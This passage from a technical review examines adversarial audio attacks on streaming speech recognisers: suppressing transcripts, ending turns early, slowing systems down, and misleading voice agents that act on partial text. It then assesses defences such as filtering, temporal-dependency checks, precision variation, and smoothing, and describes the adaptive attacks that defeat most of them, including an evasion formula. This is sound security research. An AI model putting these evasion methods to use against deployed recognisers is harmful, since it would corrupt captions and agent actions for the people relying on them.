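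Wong and Shen then computed sounds that made Whisper likely to stop within the first several tokens, a looser goal than stopping at the first. On the tiny model, this allowed a shorter sound. At 0.3 seconds, it emptied 87.6% of transcripts, compared with 37.6% for a sound computed for the stricter goal. On the small model, the looser version never produced an empty transcript, while the stricter version did 69.1% of the time. Wong and Shen say the computation for the small model had not converged, so the method may be better than this result suggests.

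They also conclude that partial suppression works at lower volumes, but the evidence is weaker. At one-sixteenth of the amplitude that Raina and colleagues allowed, the tiny model's WER rose from about 37% to 97%. Yet its transcripts kept about 110 of their usual 122 words, and their BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with the correct one, fell only from 0.65 to 0.56. A transcript with nearly every word wrong should score far lower, so these figures are hard to reconcile.

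A partial transcript could be more useful to an attacker than an empty one. A user who sees no captions knows that something has failed, but a sentence that breaks off after a few correct words can look complete.

As a defence, Wong and Shen tried a low-pass filter, which weakens frequencies above a chosen cut-off. On the tiny model, a 6.5 kHz cut-off reduced the share of empty transcripts from 100% to 37%, and a 7 kHz cut-off reduced it to 35%. The filter barely affected accuracy on clean speech. Mu-law compression, a telephony method that stores loud samples less precisely than quiet ones, gave no protection.

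The filter's results also varied with its cut-off. At 7.5 kHz, the attack succeeded almost every time. A cut-off of 5 kHz removes more of the hostile sound but left 55% of transcripts empty. Wong and Shen did not test the small model, the sounds for partial suppression, or an adaptive attack, which could move the sound's energy to frequencies that the filter lets through.

### Ending the turn too soon

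An attacker could also interfere with the component that decides which audio the recogniser receives. In many systems, this is a voice activity detector, which separates speech from silence and noise. According to *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019), a system with such a detector does not process audio that the detector classifies as noise. The paper treats this as an obstacle to its attack, which hides voice commands in sounds that people hear as noise. An attacker who wants to suppress speech could try to make the detector classify real speech as noise, so that the recogniser never receives it.

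Endpointers are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Suppose an endpointer ends an utterance after half a second of silence, and a hostile sound makes it treat the speech from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds as silent. In the storm example, the system would then finalise "there's a heavy storm". All four words are correct, but the other eight are missing, so the WER is 67%. The system might transcribe the rest as a new utterance, in which case someone reading captions would lose little, but a voice assistant would already have started to respond.

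A sound could also keep the endpointer from detecting that the speaker has finished. In a system that finalises text only at the end of the turn, all the words would then remain provisional, and the user would be left waiting for an answer. Both scenarios are hypothetical. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on the voice activity detector or endpointer of a speech recogniser, so there are no figures for how loud or how well timed the sound would have to be.

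### Making the system fall behind

An attention encoder-decoder takes longer the more tokens it generates. An attacker can therefore slow the model down by keeping it from ending its transcript, which is the reverse of silencing it.

In *SlothSpeech*, Haque, Shah and colleagues (2023) tested a slowdown attack on three recognisers. For each complete recording, they used the model's parameters to compute a perturbation that made the end-of-sentence token less probable. On LibriSpeech, the average time the recogniser Speech2Text took per recording rose from 0.22 to 8.7 seconds. It wrote 1,001 tokens every time, the limit the researchers had set, so the size of the slowdown depends on that limit.

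Whisper slowed down much less, averaging 0.64 seconds instead of 0.38. But its slowest case, on another collection of recordings, took 6.0 seconds, while no clean recording there took more than 0.8.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MORE*, made Whisper produce much longer outputs. Their perturbation first makes the transcript wrong and then makes the model repeat itself. In one example, Whisper wrote "and her voice" about a hundred times. With a perturbation 35 dB below the speech, the average LibriSpeech transcript grew from 22 tokens to between 214 and 301, depending on the model's size. The largest model, which resisted other attacks best, produced the longest text, and its word error rate rose from 3% to 54%.

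| Recogniser | Tokens per recording, clean and attacked | Cost per recording |
|---|---|---|
| Speech2Text, Haque and colleagues | 22 → 1,001 | 0.22 → 8.7 s, measured |
| Speech2Text2, Haque and colleagues | 24 → 153 | 0.57 → 10.7 s, measured |
| Whisper, Haque and colleagues | 23 → 43 | 0.38 → 0.64 s, measured |
| Whisper in five sizes, Gao and colleagues | 22 → 214–301 | 9.7 to 13.7 times the computation, estimated |

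Random noise of similar strength also slowed Speech2Text2, raising its average time from 0.57 to 1.7 seconds, so the adversarial perturbation doesn't explain all of the model's slowdown.

Gao and colleagues probably overestimate how much the attack increases total computation. They multiply the number of tokens by twice the number of parameters. For the largest Whisper model, with 1.55 billion parameters, this gives 68 billion operations for 22 tokens and 933 billion for 301. These figures omit the encoder, which Whisper runs once per recording, always on a 30-second window. The attack doesn't change the encoder's computation, so including it would lower the ratio between the two figures.

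Elapsed time matters more for live text, and Gao and colleagues found that it rises almost in proportion to the number of tokens. They did not report how long the attacked recordings took to process, but figures from Haque and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their version of Whisper needed about 0.26 seconds for 20 additional tokens, or 13 milliseconds per token. At that rate, a 300-token transcript would take about four seconds, though the true figure would depend on the model's size and the computer.

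Four seconds hardly matter to someone who has uploaded an hour-long lecture. In live captioning they do, especially if the system runs the recogniser repeatedly. Suppose each run takes C seconds and the next one starts as soon as it ends. Under the agreement rule, a word waits on average half a run for the next run to begin, a full run to appear in a transcript and another full run for confirmation:

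average wait = C/2 + C + C = 2.5 C

The average wait is 2.5 seconds with one-second runs and 10 seconds with four-second runs. The hostile sound stays in the audio buffer until the program removes it, so the delay can recur at every update. A word might also become final along with the hostile text around it, because a phrase the model produces in two successive runs satisfies the agreement rule.

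This calculation is hypothetical, since neither group attacked a streaming recogniser or measured a growing backlog. Both also used offline attackers, so the results don't show that someone could cause the same slowdown with a loudspeaker.

Some streaming designs limit this kind of attack. Haque and colleagues left CTC models out of their tests because the length of the audio fixes the number of labels these models calculate. The same reasoning applies to Voxtral Realtime, which outputs one token for every 80 ms frame. A hostile sound could change those tokens, but the model would still produce only 12.5 per second.

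### When software acts on early text

If a voice agent acts on partial results, the attacker needs the text to be wrong only at the moment the agent uses it. In the attacked storm example, "every" appeared at 1.0 seconds in both cases. The agreement rule stopped it from becoming final in one of them, but an agent acting on partial results would have used the wrong word in both.

Missing words can be more dangerous to an agent than gibberish, which it may reject. Suppose a customer says "cancel the order if it hasn't shipped yet". If the transcript stops after "order", the agent receives a clear instruction without its condition. A delay can have a similar effect. If the customer says "Monday, no, Tuesday", the agent may book Monday before the recogniser has transcribed the correction.

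Agents that answer in speech can also fall behind while producing their replies. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that take in speech and generate speech directly, including a small one designed for low-delay conversation. Faint perturbations increased the average reply from about 200 tokens to more than 900. On the two main models, 87% and 84% of replies reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, often with long stretches of silence. These were again offline attacks with full knowledge of the model, and the experiments did not involve committed text.

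In the GhostPrefix work, Liu and colleagues passed transcripts corrupted by the attack to a voice assistant and an AI note-taking tool, which misinterpreted what people had said. This doesn't show that acting on text early made the harm worse, because the same false text could have misled software that waited for the end of the utterance. None of these studies documents a case in which an attacker corrupted a partial result and a voice agent acted on it before the recogniser could correct the text.

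## Does waiting longer make a transcript harder to attack?

More look-ahead gives a recogniser more speech to use in correcting a word, but it also gives an attacker more audio to use in changing that word. The most direct evidence on which effect is stronger comes from 2022 experiments by Shao and colleagues. A short look-ahead protected their recogniser well against an attacker who had not accounted for it, but hardly at all against one who had.

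### What extra audio adds

Suppose noise covers "heavy" in the storm sentence, and the recogniser has to choose between "heavy" and "every". In a simplified model, each stretch of audio i adds evidence s_i for the correct word, and the attacker's sound can remove at most a_i of it. The recogniser gets the word right if

Σ s_i > Σ a_i

where both sums run over all the audio the recogniser receives before it decides. Look-ahead adds a term to each sum, so another half-second helps only if it brings more evidence than the attacker can remove there.

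Suppose the sound of a word favours "heavy" over "every" by 6 points, and an attacker can remove 5 of them. "Heavy" still wins by 1. The next half-second contains "storm", which adds 2 points because people often say "heavy storm". If the attacker doesn't alter that half-second, the lead grows to 3. If the attacker can remove 4 points there too, the lead drops to −1 and the recogniser writes "every".

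Real recognisers do not add up evidence this neatly, but the model shows why the length of the hostile sound matters. A longer look-ahead lets the recogniser use the clean speech that follows a short burst, but if the hostile sound covers the whole recording, each additional second may help the attacker more than the recogniser.

Shao and colleagues argue that a recogniser that draws on distant audio lets an attacker spread the change needed for one word over the entire recording. In a four-second recording at 16 kHz, that means 64,000 samples. The word "heavy" ends at 0.8 seconds, so with a look-ahead of 0.16 seconds only the first 15,360 samples can affect it. An amplitude cap applies to each sample separately, so more samples give the attacker more influence without a louder sound. A short look-ahead does little to protect words near the end, because the recogniser still uses all the earlier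 audio.

### An attack computed for the whole recording

Shao and colleagues tested a CTC model with a 12-layer encoder. They trained it with all past audio and a randomly varied amount of look-ahead, so the same model could run at any of their look-ahead settings. They attacked it with 500 steps of PGD, using the model's parameters and the complete recording. For each recording they picked a target sentence of similar length, which makes the attack easier.

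They computed every perturbation with full look-ahead, then ran the same attacked audio through the model with shorter look-ahead. In their example sentence, the louder attack had an SNR of about 20 dB and the quieter one about 36 dB.

| Look-ahead | WER, clean speech | Target WER, louder attack | Target WER, quieter attack | WER against the spoken words, quieter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.67% | 18.98% | 70.83% | 87.11% |
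| 2 s | 4.44% | 37.50% | 86.57% | 69.33% |
| 0.64 s | 4.44% | 50.93% | 89.35% | 63.11% |
| 0.32 s | 5.33% | 55.56% | 88.43% | 63.56% |
| 0.16 s | 7.56% | 61.11% | 98.15% | 61.33% |

Cutting the look-ahead to 0.16 seconds more than tripled the target WER of the louder attack, so the recogniser no longer output most of the attacker's sentence. It may still have transcribed the speaker's words badly. Shao and colleagues do not report the WER against the spoken words for the louder attack, but under the quieter attack it was 61% even at the shortest look-ahead.

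The short look-ahead also made the recogniser less accurate even when it was not under attack. On all of LibriSpeech's cleaner test set, the WER rose from 3.53% to 5.88%, and on the harder set it rose from 8.52% to 12.01%.

Shortening the look-ahead ultimately raised the WER under three weaker attacks, each with only seven PGD steps. Under the faintest attack, the WER rose from 24.89% with full look-ahead to 29.78% at every shorter setting. Under the loudest, it rose from 107.11% to 112.44% at 0.16 seconds. Under the middle one, it was 75.11% with full look-ahead, dipped to 70.22% at 2 seconds and ended at 77.33%.

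These weak attacks are the closest the study comes to untargeted attacks, because Shao and colleagues scored them only by how much they damaged the correct transcript. But they computed all five attacks to push the transcript towards a target sentence. They never ran a strong attack designed only to cause errors, so the study cannot show how look-ahead affects that kind of attack.

They also tried the idea on a non-streaming recogniser, cutting each recording into pieces that the encoder processed separately. Two-second pieces raised the target WER of the louder attack from 42.13% to 86.57%, but also raised the WER on clean speech from 4.89% to 28.89%. This recogniser had been trained only on full utterances and transcribed fragments poorly.

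### An attack computed for the right setting

The protection in the table has two possible causes. A short look-ahead may itself restrict the attacker, or any change of setting may spoil a perturbation that fits one exact calculation, just as targeted attacks often fail on close copies of a recogniser. Shao and colleagues suggest both. In an adaptive test that helps to separate them, they recomputed the louder attack at each of the shorter settings and tried every combination.

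The table shows the target WER. The last column repeats the results for the attack computed with full look-ahead.

| Recogniser's look-ahead | Attack for 0.16 s | Attack for 0.32 s | Attack for 0.64 s | Attack for 2 s | Attack for full look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 s | 20.37% | 33.80% | 40.74% | 37.50% | 61.11% |
| 0.32 s | 31.02% | 20.83% | 30.09% | 29.63% | 55.56% |
| 0.64 s | 50.93% | 32.41% | 17.59% | 18.52% | 50.93% |
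| 2 s | 50.00% | 43.06% | 37.04% | 13.43% | 37.50% |

When the attack matched the recogniser's look-ahead setting, the target WER was 20.37% at 0.16 seconds, 13.43% at 2 seconds and 18.98% with full look-ahead. Moving from full look-ahead to 0.16 seconds therefore added only 1.4 percentage points to the target WER, compared with 42 points when the attack was not matched, so matching removed most of the protection. The matched results do not rise or fall steadily with look-ahead, since the 2-second setting was easier to attack than both shorter and longer ones.

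The attacker does not always need to match the recognizer's exact wait time. With a 0.64-second wait, a sound computed for a 2-second wait worked almost as well as one computed for 0.64 seconds, with a target WER of 18.52% compared with 17.59%.

Shao and colleagues still see some benefit in short chunks. They average each attack over the four recogniser settings and find that attacks computed with less look-ahead have a higher target WER. They report averages of 34.11% for the attack at 0.16 seconds, then 32.52%, 31.36% and 24.77%. However, the 34.11% covers only the first three of the four entries in its column. All four average 38.08%, which makes the trend stronger.

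However, three of the four entries in each average pair an attack with a recogniser setting it does not match. The averages therefore describe an attacker who has to use one sound without knowing the setting. An operator needs the row averages, which show how each recogniser setting performs against the four adaptive attacks. From the shortest setting to the longest, these are 33.1%, 27.9%, 29.9% and 35.9%. The 2-second look-ahead did best by this measure, so the table gives an operator no clear reason to prefer a short one.

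All these differences are based on little speech. Shao and colleagues say they used the first 100 recordings of the test set, which would contain about 2,000 words at LibriSpeech's usual length. But every rate they print for this model matches a whole number of words divided by 225 for the spoken text or 216 for the target text, which suggests they used only about 11 recordings. The gap between 20.37% and 13.43% would then be 15 words, and a single recording on which the attack failed could account for it. The drop from 61.11% to 20.37% would be 88 words, which is harder to explain by one or two unusual recordings.

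### Look-ahead without early commitment

Shao and colleagues varied how much later audio the encoder used for each moment of speech. They rejoined the encoder's outputs before decoding and did not change when words became final, so the experiment does not show what happens when a recogniser fixes its text early.

Early commitment could have changed their results in either direction, since it rules out later repairs as well as later damage.

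A look-ahead setting is also a poor guide to the commitment delay, as Zheng's measurements showed. To study commitment, an experimenter would have to keep the encoder's look-ahead fixed and change only the rule that makes words final, for example by holding back zero, two or four tokens.

### When the attacker waits longer

Xie and colleagues varied how long the attacker in Semantic Gambit listens before playing three seconds of noise. With no processing delay, the recogniser's word error rate was 35.63% after one second of listening and 20.57% after four. They suggest that more clean speech at the start gives the recogniser better context for the disturbed words.

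The recogniser transcribed the complete utterance in every test, so its delay never changed. If the explanation is right, it concerns earlier speech, which a streaming recogniser can also use without adding delay.

Recording length also confounds the comparison. A test with four seconds of listening and three of noise needs recordings of at least seven seconds, while with one second of listening, four seconds is enough. The test set therefore shrank from 1,850 recordings to 1,051 longer ones. The same damage produces a lower WER in a longer recording. If the noise ruins eight words, the WER is 40% in a 20-word recording and 20% in a 40-word one. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this confound. In the one-second test, the median WER was 93% for recordings of 6 to 15 words and 27% for longer ones.

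Their other results suggest that utterance length explains part of the decline. PGD computed with the whole recording does not depend on listening time, but its WER also fell, from 17.01% to 12.18%. When the live attacker needed half a second to prepare the sound, the WER was 16.26%, 20.32%, 21.17% and 19.12% after one, two, three and four seconds of listening, so it no longer fell steadily. A version of the attack that used only sound became stronger overall, with its WER rising from 15.15% to 19.85%.

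Scoring only the three disturbed seconds would remove most of the dilution. Xie and colleagues did this when they played the sounds to HuBERT, a different recogniser. With no delay, the median WER in those seconds fell from 55.6% after one second of listening to 14.3% after four, but with a one-second delay it rose from 33.3% to 50.0%. These results don't establish whether clean speech before an attack protects the words that follow.

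Clean speech on both sides of an attack is not enough to protect a transcript. Wav2Vec2 received clean audio before and after the noise, and its WER still reached 35.63%. The sounds computed for Wav2Vec2 barely affected the small Whisper model, whose average WER was 4.4% compared with about 4% without an attack. Xie and colleagues mention Whisper's access to the surrounding clean audio as one possible reason. Wav2Vec2 had the same audio, so differences between the models probably explain more of the failure to transfer.

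### Delay under ordinary noise

Recent results on background noise support waiting more strongly. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez (2026), in *Oído*, built a recogniser for a five-dollar microcontroller and trained one model to process audio either in 1.28-second chunks or as a whole recording. In chunked mode, the look-ahead shrinks from up to 1.28 seconds at the start of a chunk to none at the end.

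Across 300 recordings tested under 14 conditions, including clean speech, car and kitchen noise, competing talkers and echo, the average word error rate (WER) was 9.0% when the audio was processed in chunks and 6.2% when the whole recording was used. On clean speech from the full test set, the rates were 4.86% and 3.43%. Using the whole recording removed about 30% of the errors in both cases, so the extra context did not reduce errors by a larger proportion in noise than on clean speech.

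Before Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez added noise and echo to the streaming model's training recordings, its average WER over the 14 conditions was 12.0% with chunks and 8.9% with the whole recording. After the additional training, the model was about as accurate with chunks as it had been with the whole recording, so training mattered about as much as context. They timed the final text from the end of the speech, so these results concern look-ahead rather than words committed while a person is talking.

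Other evidence, from audio that nobody had tampered with, suggests that the benefit levels off. *StreamHear* (2026) compares five look-ahead settings, with nominal delays from 80 ms to 1.12 seconds, on recordings of company earnings calls. The error rate stopped improving at about 560 ms, and for the main model, increasing the delay from 160 ms to 1.12 seconds lowered it by only 0.2 percentage points. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) compares chunks of 80 and 160 ms and links the longer ones to better transcripts of long, noisy recordings.

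*Beyond the Utterance* (2026) found that recognisers trained and tested with longer stretches of audio coped better with loud background music. The shortest stretch was 10 seconds, and the paper compared total context, not look-ahead. A live recogniser could get some of that context from speech it has already received, without waiting longer.

None of these results can replace an attack test. In the simplified model, random noise sometimes removes evidence for the right word and sometimes adds it, so much of its effect cancels out. Over 16 equal and independent stretches of audio, the typical effect of random noise is only four times its effect over one stretch. An attacker who removes evidence for the right word in every stretch has 16 times the effect. The recogniser's evidence also grows 16-fold. Waiting therefore helps a great deal against random noise but may not help at all against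 the attacker.

Xie and colleagues' attack raised the WER by up to 34 percentage points, while equally strong white noise over the same three seconds changed it by less than 0.2 points. Noise also stays the same when an operator changes the look-ahead, but an attacker can compute a new sound, as Shao and colleagues did very successfully.

### Choosing a delay

An operator first needs to know what the delay setting controls. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* describes a system in which the adjustable chunks and look-ahead affect only the provisional text. Changing them could affect an agent that acts on partial results, but not the final transcript.

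Products differ greatly in how long they wait before finalising text. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested 13 live configurations on 106 English messages. Five never finalised any text before the audio ended. The other eight finalised some text before the end on 52% to 99% of messages, but even the quickest, Deepgram, took a median of 5.3 seconds from the start of the audio to do so. In such services, hostile sound may be able to change the opening words for much longer than the delay users see on screen would suggest.

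The matched tests show no setting to be safe against prepared recordings meant to produce a chosen sentence. A short look-ahead may stop a sound computed for the whole recording from working, but an operator cannot count on the attacker using such a sound. NVIDIA's *nemotron speech streaming en 0.6b* (2026), for example, is a public transducer with selectable chunks of 80, 160, 560 or 1,120 ms, so anyone can download it and compute a separate sound for each chunk size. An operator can test the chosen setting the same way, but should not rely on a test that reuses sounds computed for a different one.

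Keeping the setting secret could help somewhat. The mismatched attacks in the adaptive test had target WERs from 18.52% to 50.93%, so the benefit ranged from almost none to substantial. Shao and colleagues also propose changing the chunk lengths at random, but report no results. An attacker could respond by optimising one sound over many chunk lengths, as Li and colleagues optimised their pulse over many starting times.

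There is even less evidence about attacks meant only to cause errors. The seven-step attacks give no reason to shorten the look-ahead, which would certainly reduce accuracy on ordinary speech. They also don't show that lengthening it would protect the transcript.

The system of Jia and colleagues waits only when the recogniser is unsure, so it does not wait when the recogniser is confidently wrong. They note that some wrong words sound convincing until a later word rules them out. A targeted attack tries to produce such mistakes. On recordings unlike the training data, the system waited more often without making fewer errors, which suggests that hostile sound could add delay without improving accuracy.

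The delay also determines how long a live attacker has to react. Xie and colleagues needed 0.56 to 0.73 seconds to turn what they had heard into a new sound. Zheng measured a median delay of 1.17 seconds with *Voxtral Realtime* set to 480 ms, which would leave about half a second for a sound prepared in response to a word to reach the recogniser in time. At the 80 ms setting, about a tenth of a second would remain.

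A shorter delay would therefore make it harder for an attacker to target a word after hearing it, but would not stop Semantic Gambit or a universal perturbation, because neither requires the attacker to hear the word first.

A longer delay could help against a short disturbance if the look-ahead extends past its end. The pulse used by Li and colleagues lasted half a second, so a one-second look-ahead would include clean speech after every word the pulse covered. The noise used by Xie and colleagues lasted three seconds, so the same look-ahead would contain only disturbed audio for words that end in the first two seconds. Those words would need a look-ahead of up to three seconds to reach clean speech, and an attacker can increase that by playing sound for longer.

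## Which defences fit within the delay of a live system?

A defence can protect committed text only if it works before the recogniser commits the word, often within about a second. Its delay depends on how much later audio it needs and how much computation it adds. It should also reduce accuracy on clean speech only slightly, and it has to still work against an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knows about the defence can compute a perturbation designed to overcome it.

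Simple audio processing is fast but fails against attacks designed to get past it. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) rounded the samples more coarsely, halved the sampling rate or smoothed each sample with its neighbours before DeepSpeech transcribed the complete recording. All three methods weakened attacks computed without them. Attacks computed with the processing in place succeeded on 90 to 100% of recordings, though the added sound had to be louder.

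Defences from earlier sections have similar gaps. A matched attack removed most of the protection that short chunks gave, and the word error rate was still 47% with the denoiser. Adversarial training made recognition of clean speech less accurate, and Wong and Shen did not test their low-pass filter against an adaptive attack.

### Comparing the beginning with the whole

Yang and colleagues were more hopeful about temporal-dependency detection, which detects attacks without trying to remove them. The recogniser transcribes the first part of a recording on its own, usually half, and then the whole recording. The detector compares the short transcript with the same length of text from the start of the full one and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a set threshold.

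On clean speech, the transcript of a recording's first half nearly matches the start of the full transcript. DeepSpeech transcribed one recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home" and its first half as "then good bye said the raps", with one word in six wrong. It transcribed an attacked recording as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half alone as "he goes cancer". The attacker had computed the perturbation for the whole recording.

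Researchers score such detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Temporal-dependency detection scored 0.930 on LibriSpeech and 0.936 on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings.

Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector. Their best attempt asked for the right text twice, once from the whole recording and once from its first part, marked k:

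minimise, over δ, ‖δ‖² + c · [ L(f(x + δ), y\*) + L(f((x + δ)_k), y\*_k) ]

When the attacker and detector both cut the recording in half, the detector's AUC fell to 0.61. When the detector chose the cut at random, its AUC was 0.89, or 0.79 against an attacker who had prepared for three different cuts. Yang and colleagues concluded that the random version was robust.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) defeated this detector using nearly the same formula as the earlier attempt, with cuts at 25, 50 and 75% of the recording all at once. Every attack produced the chosen sentence and also fooled the detector when it cut at random points. The median size of the largest change to any sample rose from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536, which makes the added sound about 1 dB louder. The paper suggests that the earlier attempt failed because of details in how the attack was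 programmed.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, evaded this detector in another way. They changed each audio sample by at most a fixed fraction of its value, so the perturbation follows the shape of the speech. The first half of a recording altered to transcribe as "please delete the last transaction record" then transcribes as "please delete the last". Liu and Ditzler (2020), in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency*, also designed attacks to evade the detector.

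The check still detects attacks that were not designed to evade it. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, tested it on 12 recognisers, including versions of Whisper, and measured AUCs from 0.81 to 0.96. They had to exclude utterances of one or two words because the check failed completely on them.

### Could the check run while someone is talking?

As published, the check requires the full transcript, so it cannot finish before the speaker does. In the four-second storm sentence, the attack made "every" final at 2.0 seconds. If the endpointer requires half a second of silence, the alarm comes at 4.5 seconds at the earliest, 2.5 seconds after the mistake became permanent.

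A rolling version would compare each new transcript with the previous one instead of waiting for the end. The agreement rule in Whisper-Streaming already makes a similar comparison, but when the transcripts conflict, it waits. An operator could add an alarm for unusually many conflicts with almost no extra computation, because the program already produces these transcripts.

The alarm would need a high threshold. Clean speech also causes revisions, such as the change from "store" to "storm", and noisy or spontaneous speech causes more. A live system would also run the check many times per utterance. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks would give at least one false alarm in about 40% of utterances. The published version does worst when it has only a few words to compare, as it would early in a sentence.

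The rolling check is useless for a recogniser that never revises its output, because each transcript extends the previous one whether or not someone is attacking the system. The check could be applied to DeepSpeech because DeepSpeech used the audio in both directions, so later audio could change earlier text. To use the check, a live system that never revises its output would need to run a second recogniser that does.

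Another possible defence is to run a second copy of the recogniser that starts afresh every few seconds, without the earlier audio, and compare its text with that of the main copy. This might expose a sound that spoils later words by leaving the recogniser in a bad state, as the prepended sounds may do to transducers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* suggests a related check, as an exercise for the reader, of transcribing the two halves of the audio separately and seeing whether they add up to the full transcript. An attacker could respond by repeating the sound, and Liu and colleagues point out in their GhostPrefix work that a nearby loudspeaker could play their sound periodically.

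No published work on temporal dependency has tested any of this. Yang and colleagues, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and Pizarro and colleagues all tested complete recordings. There is little reason to expect a rolling check to help much against a prepared recording, because the attacker already has to keep successive transcripts consistent to get a wrong word past an agreement rule. Keeping them consistent would be harder for a live attacker, but nobody has measured how much harder.

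### Running the recogniser at several precisions

The method of Pizarro and colleagues needs no later audio. It changes the format in which a neural network's numbers are stored, using FP32, which has 32 bits per number, and FP16 and BF16, which both have 16 but divide them up differently. Changing the format slightly changes the rounding at every step. Clean speech usually still gives the same transcript, but a perturbation fitted to one exact calculation may stop working.

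The simplest use is to pick a format at random for each recording, which needs no extra pass. On LibriSpeech's cleaner test set, this changed the word error rate of ten of the 12 recognisers by no more than 0.02 percentage points. The other two, both attention encoder-decoders, got worse by 0.2 and 0.9 points.

Choosing the format at random gives modest protection. Pizarro and colleagues computed targeted attacks for one format and then let the recogniser choose its format at random. The average target WER rose from almost zero in most cases to between 10% and 52%, depending on the recogniser. But 34 to 73% of the transcripts still matched the attacker's sentence exactly, because one draw in three picks the format the attacker prepared for and some perturbations still work in a different format. The results don't show whether the remaining transcripts recovered what the speaker had said,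 since the scores compare them only with the attacker's sentence.

The second use is detection. The system transcribes the audio in all K formats and averages the differences between the transcripts:

D(x) = 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} WER(f_i(x), f_j(x))

With three formats, D is the average of three comparisons. A high D flags the recording as a possible attack. Against attacks computed for a single format, the AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 and was lowest on the Transformer models. The check took an average of 0.08 seconds per recording for a CTC model on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 7.36 seconds for an older detector that searches for the amount of noise needed to change the transcript.

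An adaptive attack defeated this defence. Pizarro and colleagues computed one perturbation for all three formats at once and tested it on German speech with three CTC models. Every attack produced the target sentence, and the AUC fell to between 0.47 and 0.48, no better than chance. The sound was only 1 to 2 dB louder than in the ordinary attack. Choosing the format at random can't help either, because the perturbation works in all three. In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* had already broken a similar defence for image classifiers, in which models of different precision voted.

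A combined detector, which also measures entropy (how evenly the recogniser spreads its probability over the possible tokens) in each of the three formats, forced attacks to use louder noise. Attacks still succeeded and the detector still missed them, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.53, but the noise had to be close to the level of the speech, at an SNR of −0.5 to 3.6 dB. The abstract's claim of "resistance to adaptive threats" rests on this louder noise. People in a room would hear it, but that helps only if they connect the noise with the captions and distrust the text.

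All these tests used complete recordings. A live version would be easy to build, and unlike the rolling check it would also work on a recogniser that never revises, because the three copies can disagree at any moment. But it would have to work from short pieces of text, and the extra passes would add delay if the computer can't run them in parallel. Under the agreement rule, running three half-second passes in a row instead of one would raise the average wait from 1.25 to 3.75 seconds.

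### Asking a second recogniser

A defence can compare transcripts from two different models instead of from the same model in two formats. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) did this by running a second recogniser in parallel. The check added 0.065 seconds to an average recognition time of 8.8 seconds, which was already far too slow for live captions. It also caught more than 90% of recordings in which added noise had pushed the word error rate above 80%.

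A variant that needs less computation repeats only the last step. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (2021) adds noise to the recogniser's raw scores for each possible output and measures how much the transcript changes. It reports 100% accuracy on attacks fed in as files and over 95% on attacks played through the air.

Neither set of figures establishes what happens when the attacker knows about the check. The attack on three number formats suggests that an attacker could also get around a second recogniser, by computing one sound that fools both models. That would be harder with two very different models, since targeted perturbations rarely carried over between older recognisers. Attacks that only aim to cause errors would more often damage both transcripts, but probably in different ways, so comparing them might still reveal the attack.

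A detector alone doesn't recover the speaker's words. After an alarm, a live system can hold back the text, mark it as doubtful or ask the speaker to repeat it. In each case, an attacker who only wants to disrupt the captions partly succeeds.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing is meant to keep the transcript correct under attack. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) made 16 copies of each recording, added different random noise to each and combined the 16 transcripts. The recogniser has learned to tolerate this noise, which is meant to mask the quieter adversarial perturbation.

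The vote has to work word by word. When Olivier and Raj transcribed 100 noisy copies of a recording, they typically got 100 different transcripts, so a vote on whole transcripts would usually have no winner. They therefore used ROVER, a program that lines up the transcripts by the timing of their words and picks the most common word at each position.

DeepSpeech2 was trained on noisy speech beforehand. When there was no attack, the defence raised its word error rate (WER) on the 100 recordings used for the attacks from 8% to 11% with weaker noise and to 14% with stronger noise. With a filter to remove some of the noise instead of the extra training, the WER rose to 17% and 31% respectively.

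Smoothing holds up better than the detectors under adaptive attack. Olivier and Raj gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and averaged each gradient over 16 noisy passes, so that the randomness would not hide the gradient's true direction. A targeted attack still produced nearly the whole chosen sentence, but the perturbation had to be much stronger.

| Defence on DeepSpeech2 | WER without an attack | SNR at which the targeted attack succeeds |
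|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Smoothing, weaker noise | 11% | 14 dB |
| Smoothing, stronger noise | 14% | 8 dB |

With the stronger noise, the attacker needed about 80 times as much energy. With the weaker noise, smoothing was only 2 dB better than MP3 compression, which takes far less computation. Untargeted PGD raised DeepSpeech2's WER to 100% at an SNR of 25 dB without a defence, but with smoothing it did so only when the SNR fell to 10 to 15 dB.

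The method also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a noisy copy stays below a chosen WER with a probability p of more than one half. Then no perturbation smaller than R can bring that probability down to one half or less:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and R is the upper limit on the square root of the perturbation's summed squared samples. For p = 0.9, R is 1.28σ. Over a four-second recording of 64,000 samples, the defender's noise measures about 253σ on the same scale. The guarantee therefore covers only perturbations at least about 46 dB quieter than that noise. Checking the guarantee takes thousands of passes per recording, so live systems can't use it.

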